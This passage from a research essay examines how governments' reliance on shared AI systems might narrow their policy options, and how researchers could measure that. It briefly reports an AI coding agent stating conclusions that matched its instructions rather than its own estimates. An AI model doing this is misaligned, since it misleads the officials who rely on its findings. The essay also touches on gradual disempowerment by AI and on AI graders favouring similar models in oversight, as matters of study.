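Countries outside the rich world can draw on a mix of domestic and foreign AI suppliers, as India and Indonesia do. The Indian company Sarvam AI trains models mainly on Indian data, with support from a $1.1 billion government programme, but government platforms remain on AWS, according to *$100B sovereign AI boom* by the investment research firm Sacra. Indonesia developed its national model, Sahabat-AI, with help from Google Cloud, Nvidia, China's Tsinghua University and Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the openly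 available Qwen models. If Indonesian officials use Sahabat-AI, their government depends on American suppliers for some layers and on Chinese ones for another.

Giving each government a single label, such as "American" or "Chinese", would therefore be a mistake. Indonesia and a government that buys everything from OpenAI may both be vulnerable to export controls on Nvidia's chips, even though their officials get answers from different models.

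### What officials have on their desks

Canada's federal register of AI systems, published in November 2025, gives an unusually detailed view of the tools themselves. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries. Departments had developed 43.3 per cent of the systems in-house, vendors had developed 38.1 per cent, and 6.1 per cent were open-source. Microsoft accounted for 46, about three in ten of the vendor-built systems.

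This looks like much less dependence than the British cloud figures suggest, but there are reasons for caution. The register identifies who developed a tool, but a department can build its own chatbot on a model rented from an American company. Only 42 of more than 200 federal bodies appear in it, and the others may use no AI or may not have reported it yet. Of the systems listed, 44 per cent were still in development and 39 per cent were in production.

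Most of the systems also have little to do with policy choice. The border agency, for example, uses one to estimate the risk posed by low-value parcels. A mistake could delay a parcel, but it wouldn't remove a policy option from the finance ministry's list.

Tools that search, summarise and draft are the ones that matter for policy space. Das and colleagues found many of these, including CANChat, a chatbot from the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator that several other departments have adopted or adapted. They argue that such tools "subtly standardize interpretive practices" and narrow the range of perspectives in policy analysis. If they are right, this is close to the effect a measure of width should detect. But they relied on short official descriptions and didn't watch anyone at work, so the claim is a hypothesis for now.

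A register also misses the tools that officials use without permission. Between June and August 2025, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people involved in public-sector AI in the UK for *Fault Lines*. Several were concerned about council staff who used ChatGPT "secretly" or "unsafely" and sometimes pasted internal case notes into it. Interviewees also complained of having few suppliers to choose from, and one described councils as "sort of at the mercy of vendors".

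Seventeen interviews can't establish how common secret use is. They do show that purchases can both overstate and understate use, since a department may buy an assistant that nobody opens while its staff use a chatbot it never bought. Lyu and colleagues also cite a survey in which 95 per cent of UK councils were "using or exploring" generative AI, meaning AI that produces text or images. That category is too broad to help much, since it would include a council that had only discussed the technology.

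### Use by country

The widest international data come from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used a generative AI tool in a given period. Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026) reports a worldwide share of 18.8 per cent for the second quarter of 2026. The table below adds figures for France and South Korea from ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* and for South-East Asia from VietNamNet's *Việt Nam đứng sau một nước Đông Nam Á* (2026).

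| Country or group | Share using generative AI, second quarter of 2026 (%) |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 64.3 |
| France | 49.6 |
| South Korea | 40.6 |
| Global North (richer countries) | 28.8 |
| Vietnam | 27.9 |
| Malaysia | 22.6 |
| World | 18.8 |
| Global South (poorer countries) | 16.2 |
| Indonesia | 14.8 |
| Thailand | 13.4 |

Use varies widely even within one region, with Singapore's rate nearly five times Thailand's. The average gap between richer and poorer countries is also growing. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put the gap at 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025, and by the second quarter of 2026 it had reached 12.6. The ratio between the two groups has hardly changed, because use rose by about a quarter in both.

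If governments' use of AI follows that of their populations, their reliance still differs enough for researchers to compare them. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) gives some reason to expect such a link, since it lists early government adoption among the things that leading countries have in common, along with investment in digital infrastructure and training.

But in *AI Diffusion Technical Report*, Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), who developed Microsoft's measure, found that a country's AI use correlates strongly with its national income. Rich governments differ from poor ones in many ways that affect their policy space, including their debts and the size of their civil services. A researcher comparing heavy users with light ones would have to separate the effects of AI from the effects of these other differences. South Africa is a partial exception to the pattern. Its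 AI use was 23.1 per cent in the first quarter, well above the average for poorer countries, according to IT-Online's *SA holds its own as global AI adoption accelerates* (2026).

The numbers also need care because Microsoft, which sells AI, estimated them mostly from its own products. According to The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026), the data come mainly from Windows computers and Microsoft services such as Bing and Copilot. They cover Apple devices only in part, and consolidated data are missing for Russia, Iran and China. Microsoft adjusts for these gaps with figures on devices, internet access and population, so the accuracy of the estimates depends partly on the assumptions behind those adjustments.

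China is the most important case. Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe* notes that Microsoft put China's rate at 16.4 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, while official Chinese statistics had put it much higher. Microsoft's next report will cover more AI services, which ETN says should raise China's figure in particular. A jump in China's rate in that report might therefore reflect the change in measurement, and researchers tracking countries over time would need to correct for it.

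Microsoft's measure also counts someone who visited one of 19 tracked tools once the same as someone who used one every day, so it is a poor substitute for reliance, meaning how much of a government's work depends on AI. A ministry where every official tried a chatbot once would score 100 per cent on the measure, though almost none of its work would depend on AI.

### More use doesn't always mean less control

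Some researchers want indicators like these because they fear a slow loss of human influence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call it gradual disempowerment and contrast it with a sudden takeover by AI. People influence economies, cultures and states partly through explicit means such as voting and buying, and partly because these systems can't work without them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that both kinds of influence could weaken if AI replaces human labour and thinking, and that losses in one system could speed up losses in another. They think the result could be effectively irreversible, which would make early detection important.

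Gradual disempowerment is a broader idea than the narrowing of policy space. A government could lose half of its options while people still made every decision. It could also keep all 100 options and let an AI system choose among them. People would then lose control even though the width of its policy space stayed the same.

Websites such as *Tracking AI Influence* collect indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and the state. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, objects that many proposed measures don't distinguish empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. Programmers who let AI write all their code haven't necessarily lost control of anything important, and many people would be glad of the help.

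The objection applies to policy space. Suppose two finance ministries each do 80 per cent of their analytic work with AI. The first asks it to cost 40 versions of a wealth tax that its small staff never had time to study, and ends up with more open options than before. The second asks for three ways to raise revenue and sends the minister the first one listed. Both have a reliance of 0.8, but width has probably increased in the first ministry and decreased in the second.

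The post suggests supplementing adoption figures with other evidence. Researchers could interview people who use AI for a particular task, ask them whether they feel less in control, or check whether they can still predict what a system will do. They could also test for rubber-stamping by sending a human supervisor examples that ought to raise an objection and counting how many the supervisor approves. A ministry could adapt this test by removing an obvious option from an AI-drafted briefing and seeing whether anyone asks about it. One commenter replied that this kind of test finds expected mistakes more easily than institutional ones, such as officials noticing a problem but staying silent for fear of liability.

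These tests would show more about control than any count of users, but they are much harder to run in 190 countries. An international study would probably have to begin with adoption figures and treat them as a rough measure of exposure.

### Where things stand in October 2026

Dependence on a few suppliers is most widespread for chips. In *Visions of Sovereign AI*, Brause and Mulani compared 12 countries and blocs across six parts of the AI supply chain and classed only the United States and China as fully sovereign. They classed South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as partly sovereign. The EU and the UK were beginning to reduce their dependence, while Israel and Singapore were among those that remained largely dependent. The two countries that use AI most, the Emirates and Singapore, fall into different groups, so heavy use of AI doesn't always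 mean heavy dependence on foreign suppliers.

American cloud companies have a very strong position in the UK and large businesses elsewhere in Europe, though France and Schleswig-Holstein have shown that a government can move some of its systems away from them. China has its own large cloud companies. The supply of models is more divided and includes American systems that their owners can withdraw, Chinese systems that anyone can download, and national models that often combine the two.

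The premise that governments everywhere rely on the same AI is therefore partly true. Most governments outside the United States and China probably face some risk that the US government could restrict their access to chips, cloud services or models. Any policy options they all avoid because of that risk would be hard to detect by comparing these governments with one another, and the United States and China are too unusual to serve as a baseline for Portugal or Ghana.

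Governments differ more in which models their officials use and how often. If AI narrows policy space by leaving options out of briefings, comparing governments today may still reveal some of that narrowing. The governments least exposed to AI are probably in poorer countries, where few people use it. Those exposed to different models include China and perhaps some of the places where DeepSeek has gained ground. But there seems to be no published list of governments whose policy staff work without AI. Compiling one would require asking about unofficial use, and officials who use ChatGPT in secret have a reason not to admit it.

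## Can governments that use rival AI systems be compared with each other?

If researchers can't find ministries that work without AI, they could compare governments that use different systems. A government using an American company's model might serve as the baseline for one using a Chinese model. This comparison can only reveal effects that differ between the two systems, so it misses any effect they share, such as the common loss in the four-country example.

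Suppose that two governments would each treat all 100 options as open without AI, but each overlooks 20 because of its AI system, and 15 of those 20 are the same in both countries. Both governments have a width of 80, so comparing widths shows no effect. Comparing the lists of open options reveals five that are open only in the first country and five only in the second. But the 15 options closed in both countries look like ideas that no government would consider. If the two systems had dropped options independently, each with a probability of 0.2, both would have dropped only about four of the same options.

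How much researchers can learn from comparing providers therefore depends on how alike the models are. Nobody appears to have measured this similarity in the policy options that models suggest to officials. Most of the evidence on similarity comes from exam questions, and some comes from creative writing, surveys of values and budget exercises. It applies to the range of policy options by analogy.

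### Shared mistakes

Two good models will often agree because both answer correctly, so their mistakes are more informative about how similar they are. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure for multiple-choice questions called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). It adjusts the agreement between two models for how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree by chance.

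A model gives each possible answer a probability. CAPA calculates the observed agreement between two models by multiplying their probabilities for each answer, adding up the products for each question and averaging the totals over all questions.

To see how the chance agreement works, suppose that two unrelated models are each right 70 per cent of the time on questions with four answers. Both are right with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Both are wrong with a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and since there are three wrong answers, they choose the same one in a third of those cases, which adds 0.03. Their chance agreement is 0.52. The formula is:

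CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the observed agreement is 0.76, CAPA is 0.24 / 0.48 = 0.5. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and a negative value means they agree less. An older measure counted only whether both models were right or both were wrong, so two models that always made different mistakes would have looked identical. That would be a serious flaw in a study of policy options, where it matters whether two governments overlook the same ones.

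Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, the kind officials would normally use. In a separate test, nine models graded other models' answers, and all nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. A ministry that uses one company's model to check a draft from another company's model may therefore miss errors that both models make.

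*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60 per cent, against 33 per cent by chance. Among 349 models on another, where most questions had ten possible answers, it was 42 per cent against 13 per cent. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

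Provider names can mislead. In one dataset, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any link between them. Researchers who classified governments by supplier would have counted these as two different systems.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market in which each firm ranks the same applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviews the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. With real models, about 20 per cent got none. If the applicants were policy options and the firms were governments, no government would consider about a fifth of the options, even though the governments used a mixture of models.

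### What counts as too much agreement

The results look strong, but they depend on what researchers would expect from unrelated models. Many call reliance on the same or similar algorithms "algorithmic monoculture", after planting a single crop. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that measuring it requires choosing a baseline and a set of models to compare. Garg also worked on the study of correlated errors.

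Both earlier studies accounted for each model's accuracy but not for each question's difficulty. If two unrelated models both get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong, they will agree more often than their accuracy predicts. Jo and colleagues estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question, then measured how much the models agreed beyond what those estimates predicted. This excess agreement was much smaller than in the earlier analysis, and for some pairs of models it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

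This might mean that the models were never very alike. But researchers have to estimate difficulty from the models' answers, so a question looks hard if most models get it wrong. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common, the agreement beyond what difficulty predicted fell to the level of noise. It rose again as they added models from other companies. They conclude that monoculture is hardest to measure where it exists. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any amount of agreement.

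Question difficulty, like the period effect in comparisons of governments, absorbs whatever all the units have in common. If every AI system leaves out a land tax, a researcher who uses the systems' own suggestions to estimate how practical each option is will conclude that a land tax is impractical. Correcting that mistake requires evidence from outside the systems.

### Open questions

Research on open-ended questions is more relevant to government use than multiple-choice tests, because officials seldom ask AI systems multiple-choice questions, and a request for ways to raise revenue has many good answers. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended questions based on real requests to chatbots and collected 50 answers to each from 25 models. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then scored how similar the lists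 were, with 1 for a perfect match. Average scores between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, with 0.81 for China's DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

Jiang and colleagues used the similarity of answers to unrelated questions, about 0.1, as a baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) thought this was far too low, since any two answers to the same question share a topic and a vocabulary. They instead compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same question, and these pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8, the level that the earlier study had treated as a sign of convergence. In that study, 61 per cent of pairs of answers from a single model scored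 above 0.8. So the models do repeat themselves, but much less than a comparison with unrelated questions suggests.

Jiang and colleagues reported that when AI models were asked for a metaphor about time, their answers fell into two visible clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues made the same request to 15 other models and labelled the comparisons in each of the 750 answers. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of answers and a weaver in 13.6 per cent, and some answers offered several comparisons. Many rarer images also appeared, such as a candle and a glacier.

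If policy advice follows the same pattern, an official who asks once will probably get the usual option, while one who asks 50 times may also see unusual ones. The number of options a system closes off would then depend partly on how people use it. Changing the prompt also helps a little. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid clichés or the metaphor most models would choose, the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 per cent of the answers they could classify, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly.

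People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may only be repeating a human habit. Neither study had a set of human answers to check this. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some from online workers but suspected that AI had written most of them and discarded them. Kim and colleagues cite one comparison with people, by Wenger and Kenett (2025), which found that models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did.

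### American and Chinese models

Governments that use American models could be compared with those that use Chinese models, since different companies trained the models under different laws, but the models may differ less than they appear to. A 2025 study, *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, compared the answers of ten Chinese and ten American models to two questionnaires on morals and values with those of thousands of people in both countries. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Writing the questions in Chinese, or telling the model to answer as a Chinese person, made only a slight difference.

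Models differ more when a question names particular countries. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which models rated the same policy with different foreign countries supporting it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet reacted most strongly when China or Russia supported a security policy, and Google's Gemini gave much lower ratings even on economic matters. DeepSeek, when asked only for a number, gave similar ratings whichever country supported the policy. Two governments using different models could therefore get different advice about joining a Chinese initiative, and researchers might detect the difference.

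A model's advice also depends on which country receives it. In the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), models typically recommended intervention less often to China and Russia than to India, the United Kingdom and the United States. A model's origin was a poor guide to its advice, since the Chinese model Qwen2 72B was the most likely to recommend force to the United States and the American model Llama 3.1 8B was the most likely to recommend it to the United Kingdom. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) also reports clear differences between models and between countries in how often a model playing a government threatened or used nuclear weapons. Some of these differences may be sensible. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

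A researcher who compared India using one model with Britain using another would mix the effect of the model with the effect of the country. Governments also don't choose providers at random. One that picks a Chinese model may have less money or be under American sanctions, and either would affect its policy space regardless of what the model suggested.

### Dividing a social budget

*Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, 2026) is the closest thing to a test of policy advice. The study asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and xAI's Grok-4 to divide a national social budget among 12 areas. Each model did this six times for Spain and six times for Germany. The request gave the size of the budget and described the country's main problems, such as youth unemployment in Spain and the integration of refugees in Germany.

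All four models departed from real budgets in the same direction. European governments spend 40 to 45 per cent of their social budgets on pensions and older people, but the models allocated an average of only 15.3 per cent in Spain and 14.1 per cent in Germany. They allocated over 8 per cent to housing in both countries, while the real figure is about 2 per cent. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest that the models reflect public debate, where housing gets more attention than pensions.

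The two most similar models were Claude, which is American, and DeepSeek, which is Chinese. The correlation between their allocations was 0.99 for Spain and 0.97 for Germany. GPT-4o was the least like the others, and only Claude adapted its allocations much to the country.

Suppose that Spain had followed GPT-4o and Germany had followed Claude. Spain would have given 7.9 per cent to pensions and Germany 19.7 per cent, a gap of about 12 points. That gap is partly evidence about the providers, though Claude also gave the two countries different amounts. A researcher comparing the two countries would not see that both figures are far below what European governments spend.

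The study's reference shares for pensions, health, family, unemployment, disability and housing already add up to about 94 per cent, but the models also had to fund education, justice and the environment, so any adviser given that list would have allocated less to pensions. Some of the reported statistics are also impossible with six runs per model. One test statistic that can't exceed 36 is reported as 555, probably because the analysis counted parts of the same budget as separate observations. The significance tests are therefore unreliable, though the gap between 7.9 and 25.6 per cent for pensions in Spain is large enough to see without them.

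The high correlations also lack a baseline. Any sensible budget spends more on pensions than on legal aid, so two human experts working independently would also produce correlated budgets. Without knowing how strongly correlated those would be, it is hard to say whether 0.99 is unusually high.

### The missing test

A budget exercise measures how a model divides money among areas that someone else has listed, so it can't show which options the model would leave out. No published study seems to have given American, Chinese and European models the same open policy brief on behalf of several countries and counted the options they suggested.

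Such a test would not be difficult to run. Researchers could ask each model how Portugal, Ghana and Vietnam might raise an extra one per cent of national income, repeat each request many times in the country's own language and in English, and have people match the answers to a fixed list of 100 options. They could then calculate three things:

- The number of distinct options each model suggests for a country, which is a rough guide to how much it could narrow a ministry's choices.
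- The overlap between models, meaning the options that both suggest as a share of those that at least one suggests. If two models suggest 20 options each and have 12 in common, the overlap is 12 out of 28, or 43 per cent. Two models that picked 20 options at random would typically share four, an overlap of 11 per cent.
- The overlap with human advice from before officials had chatbots, such as reports by tax commissions published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

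The overlap expected by chance is too low a baseline for the overlap between models, since some taxes are more popular than others for good reasons. The overlap between two tax commissions that worked separately would be a fairer baseline. Comparing the models' suggestions with the commissions' reports would also identify options that commissions used to recommend and no model suggests. These options are the most likely to have been lost worldwide, and comparing models only with each other would never reveal them. *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025), which covers social security in China, compares models from different countries with each other and with the recommendations of human researchers.

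The old reports are an imperfect standard because models may have learned from them. A model could then seem to cover all the usual options while missing ones that an adviser would think of today.

### What people do with the answers

Even if rival models gave identical advice, governments might adopt different policies, because officials can change or ignore what a model suggests. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied finished work instead of raw answers, using 61,565 public entries made between 2019 and mid-2026 to 285 contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to write the best program for a given task.

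Programs for such tasks often need an arbitrary starting number, and programmers have long favoured 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. When ChatGPT came out, about 42 per cent of the entries that set a number used it, and by May 2026, 91.9 per cent did. Entries also became more alike in details such as variable names and how they loaded data. But people's approaches to the problems did not clearly converge over time, though Burtch found that approaches were slightly more similar in contests with more signs of AI-written code, by one of his two measures.

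His explanation is that choices people leave to the model converge, while choices they keep for themselves stay varied. For example, a programmer might specify the algorithm and leave the starting number to the AI. The two finance ministries described earlier fit this account. The one that asked for costings of 40 wealth taxes chose the options itself, while the one that asked for three ways to raise revenue left that choice to the AI. If most ministries worked like the first, rival systems could resemble each other closely without narrowing policy much. But Kaggle rewards people for beating each other with a new approach, an incentive few civil servants have.

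Policy research may vary even more. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two AI systems, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 teams of human researchers had already answered with the same data. Each system did the analysis 20 times. Codex varied its methods about as much as the human teams did, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many statistical models as Codex. Both systems' estimates mostly stayed close to the human ones.

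Rival systems can use different methods and reach the same answer without narrowing policy choice. Here, human teams provided a baseline, and their results were similar to the systems' results. Without those teams, a researcher who saw two governments receive the same finding from different companies' systems couldn't have known whether it came from the data or a shared bias. On one outcome, a combined index of support for social policy, both systems departed from the human teams in the same direction, which a comparison of the two systems alone could not have detected.

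The instructions affected the systems' stated conclusions more than the choice of system did. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, it declared support in 90 per cent of runs, up from 10 per cent, although its estimates hardly changed. Two ministries using the same system could therefore receive opposite conclusions because their officials gave it different instructions.

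### Whether monoculture does harm

Researchers disagree about whether reliance on the same algorithm is bad. Most of the argument concerns hiring. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that when firms converge on one algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any firm's own judgement. Each firm gains from adopting it, but together they lose the benefit of independent opinions. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) feared that a shared algorithm would reject some applicants everywhere and "institutionalize systemic exclusion".

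Raghavan has since co-written a defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). They reply that the number of people without a job depends on the number of jobs. Suppose three people apply to two firms that each hire one person. One applicant will go without a job whether the firms use the same ranking or different ones, and if the rankings are random, each applicant has a one in three chance of missing out either way. They add that a single algorithm is easier to check for discrimination, because one ranking explains every outcome.

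This reply doesn't carry over well to policy options. An applicant can take only one job, so a firm that loses its first choice moves on to someone else. But every government can adopt the same sales tax, so one government's choice of it doesn't force another to consider a land tax. Suppose four governments each read a briefing with three options. They may see only three different options in total if they share one system, and up to 12 if their systems are unrelated. Policy choice is more like a case where firms hire everyone who scores above a fixed threshold, and Hedden and Raghavan accept that more people get jobs in that case when firms use different algorithms.

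They take more seriously the objection that a single algorithm pools less information than several different ones and tends to favour familiar candidates over those about whom little is known. Similarly, if no AI system suggested a land tax, governments might never try one or learn whether it works. One remedy they discuss is to combine many algorithms into one, which can do at least as well as using them separately, though they are unsure that it is practical. A system that pooled the suggestions of every company's model might well widen each government's choices, but if every government bought it, researchers would lose whatever they could still learn by comparing providers.

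*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds limited harm in hiring. It sets an upper bound on how much a market can lose when firms follow shared advice, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that setting.

Even if monoculture were harmless for governments too, comparing providers could no longer show its effect. Suppose all governments adopted very similar systems and each government's width rose from 60 to 70 because the systems suggested options that officials had forgotten. Comparing providers would show no difference, and it would also show none if every width had fallen from 60 to 50.

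## Can the past, or a model of it, stand in for a world without AI?

Anyone who had measured the widths beforehand would still see a loss that every government shares. The interrupted time series, which compares a place with its own past, can be used here. *Let Time Tell* (Cho, 2026) recommends it for events that reach a whole population at once, such as wars, national laws and the COVID-19 pandemic.

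For policy space, it would have four steps:

1. For several years before a government adopts AI, ask its officials every year which options on a fixed list they treat as open.
2. Fit a trend to those answers.
3. Project the trend into the years after adoption. The projection is the counterfactual.
4. Subtract the width that officials report after adoption from the projected width. The difference is the estimated loss.

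Suppose a government's width fell by one option a year before AI, from 67 in 2015 to 60 in 2022. Continuing that trend gives a width of 56 in 2026. If officials treat only 40 options as open that year, the estimated loss is 16 options.

This figure includes losses from spillovers, which comparisons between countries miss. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini, 2026) illustrates the advantage with car theft in Buenos Aires. After a terrorist attack on a Jewish centre in 1994, police guarded some blocks, and thieves may have moved to others nearby. That would make the nearby blocks a poor baseline for the guarded ones, but it would not affect each block's earlier record of thefts. Celli and colleagues show that forecasts from such records can recover a policy's total effect even when researchers don't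 know how its spillovers spread. However, researchers have to assume that the outcome would have stayed predictable without the policy, which is hard to defend over long periods.

### A ruling with a date

Cho tested the method on *District of Columbia v. Heller*, the June 2008 US Supreme Court ruling that struck down a near-total ban on handguns in Washington, D.C. Cho used background checks to measure gun purchases in 50 jurisdictions. Over the next four months, D.C. had 15.1 more checks per 100,000 people than predicted from its own past, with a 95 per cent interval of 13.0 to 17.3. The estimates for the other 49 jurisdictions clustered around zero. Cho ended the study period in October because Barack Obama's election in November might have led gun owners to buy more guns for fear of new restrictions, which would have been hard to separate from the effect of the ruling.

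The ruling suits the method unusually well because it took effect on a single day and D.C. residents couldn't legally buy handguns in anticipation. The law barely changed elsewhere, so the other jurisdictions could also be used to check whether something else had raised purchases across the country that summer. The spread of AI through governments has no single date and might leave no unaffected places for comparison.

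Four months would also be too short for studying AI, because some losses, such as the loss of experienced staff, may take years to appear. The projection would then have to cover several years of elections and economic shocks. Cho warns that new events become more likely to disturb the trend as time passes, so short studies are more credible.

Researchers can test a projection with a placebo check, in which they pretend the cause arrived earlier than it did. If the method finds an effect in a year when nothing happened, it is unreliable. Cho ran this check on segmented regression, the standard approach, which fits straight lines before and after the event. Segmented regression produced false effects in 58 to 67 per cent of the periods before the ruling. Cho's own approach, which produced none, keeps every curve consistent with the past, within limits on how complicated the curve can be, and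 widens its range of uncertainty as it projects further. Passing the check doesn't prove a method is right, as Cho acknowledges, because a calm period before the event doesn't test how the method handles a new shock after it.

### The years before ChatGPT

The years just before governments began using chatbots were turbulent. The pandemic began in 2020. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and inflation reached its highest level in decades in many countries that year. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Since then, higher interest rates have made public debt more expensive, and many European governments have begun to rearm.

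Each of these events could change policy space without AI. In 2020, governments paid the wages of millions of private employees, which many finance ministries would have ruled out a year earlier. The resulting debt later made other spending harder to propose, and rearmament competes for the same money.

A temporary rise in width can distort a projection, as an invented example shows. Suppose a government's width was 60 from 2015 to 2019, rose to 75 from 2020 to 2022 while emergency measures were acceptable, and then returned to 60. Suppose also that AI had no effect. A researcher who fits a straight line to the years 2015 to 2022 will project a width of about 86 for 2026 and conclude that AI closed 26 options. A researcher who uses only the years up to 2019 will project 60 and correctly find no loss.

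Stopping at 2019 doesn't work in every case. If pandemic debts had permanently closed eight options, the same projection would count their loss as an effect of AI.

Averaging over many countries reduces forecast errors that vary randomly between countries, but not errors that all countries share. Botosaru, Giacomini and Weidner (2023), in *Forecasted Treatment Effects*, forecast each unit from its own past and then average the differences between forecast and outcome. The individual forecasts can be inaccurate, provided they are right on average. If 190 forecasts typically miss by 10 options in random directions, their average will typically miss by only about 0.7. But if a recession that nobody could forecast closes four options in every country, the average will be wrong by about four, however many countries the researchers add. Botosaru and colleagues explicitly assume in their basic method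 that no such shocks occur.

They suggest two remedies for such a shock. One is a comparison group that experienced the shock without the cause being studied. A worldwide study of AI has no such group. The other is a second outcome that the shock affected but the cause didn't. For policy space, this might be the width of the space in a field where officials work without AI. If family law were such a field and had lost 8 options while tax policy had lost 20, AI would account for 12 of the options lost in tax policy. But this assumes that the shock hit both fields equally, and rearmament probably closes more options in tax and spending than in family law.

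### A weighted mix of other countries

When no single country closely matches the one being studied, researchers often combine several. *Synthetic Control* describes the method, which Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced in 2003. Researchers give each place in a "donor pool" of unaffected places a weight of zero or more, chosen so that the weighted average resembles the affected place before the event. That average then serves as the counterfactual. For example, a synthetic Portugal might be 50 per cent Spain, 30 per cent Greece and 20 per cent Slovenia.

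All three countries went through the same pandemic and inflation as Portugal, so researchers don't have to forecast those shocks. But the policy being studied must not affect the outcome in the donor regions, according to the Tax Policy Center's *The Synthetic Control Method as a Tool*.

If every government uses AI, this condition fails, and the method can fail to detect an effect. In the four-country example, an even mix of countries A and C has a width of 50 before AI and 28 afterwards, the same as country B. The estimated effect on B is therefore zero, although B lost 22 options.

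Using only the few governments without AI would not solve the problem. Spillovers may have reached them too, and most are probably poor. According to the Tax Policy Center, the donors must resemble the affected place, and some mix of them must be able to reproduce it. No weighted average of countries with low incomes and small civil services will look like France. Abadie (2021) warns in *Using Synthetic Controls* that applying the method mechanically, without regard to context, may produce misleading estimates.

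### What ministries forget

Comparing a government with its own past requires knowing how wide its policy space used to be. No government appears to have measured this every year before 2022, so researchers would have to reconstruct it from memory and documents.

Memory is a poor guide to the past. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described "shifting baselines", in which each generation of scientists takes the fish stocks it first encountered as normal and measures decline from there. Fishers do the same. When researchers asked fishers of different ages about their best day, the old ones had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as the young ones, and few of the young knew that large fish had ever been common. According to The Solutions Journal, the error can become law if, for example, rules require a stock to recover to its level of 20 years earlier, when it was already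 depleted.

Officials could lose options in the same way. Suppose that in 2020 a ministry's staff treated 60 of 100 options as open. By 2035, nobody remembers 20 of the 100, including 12 of the open ones. If a researcher then draws up a new list with the staff's help, it has 80 options, and the staff treat 48 of them as open. The share is still 60 per cent, so policy space seems unchanged even though 12 open options have been forgotten.

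A list of options drawn up before AI would prevent this mistake. The raw material includes:

- options papers and costings, especially for ideas that ministers rejected
- responses to public consultations
- reports by independent commissions and advisory bodies
- lists that officials used to prepare budgets and spending reviews

These documents need protection now, and officials who did the work before chatbots should be interviewed before they retire, which will be soon. Consultation responses from after 2022 are less useful, since AI may have written many of them. Preserving human-only decision tracks from now on would create a new baseline rather than record the old one.

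Old documents may omit ideas that officials dropped because they expected a bad reaction, as in Gary. They also record options that officials discussed but considered impossible. Researchers would therefore have to judge which options were open, and interviews could help.

In Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"*, Pauly argues that people who want to resist forgetting have to use this kind of evidence, even though many of his colleagues dismiss it as anecdotal. An imperfect record of the options a tax commission considered in 2010 is better evidence than a questionnaire answered in 2035 by people who have never heard of many of those options.

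### Earth without the emissions

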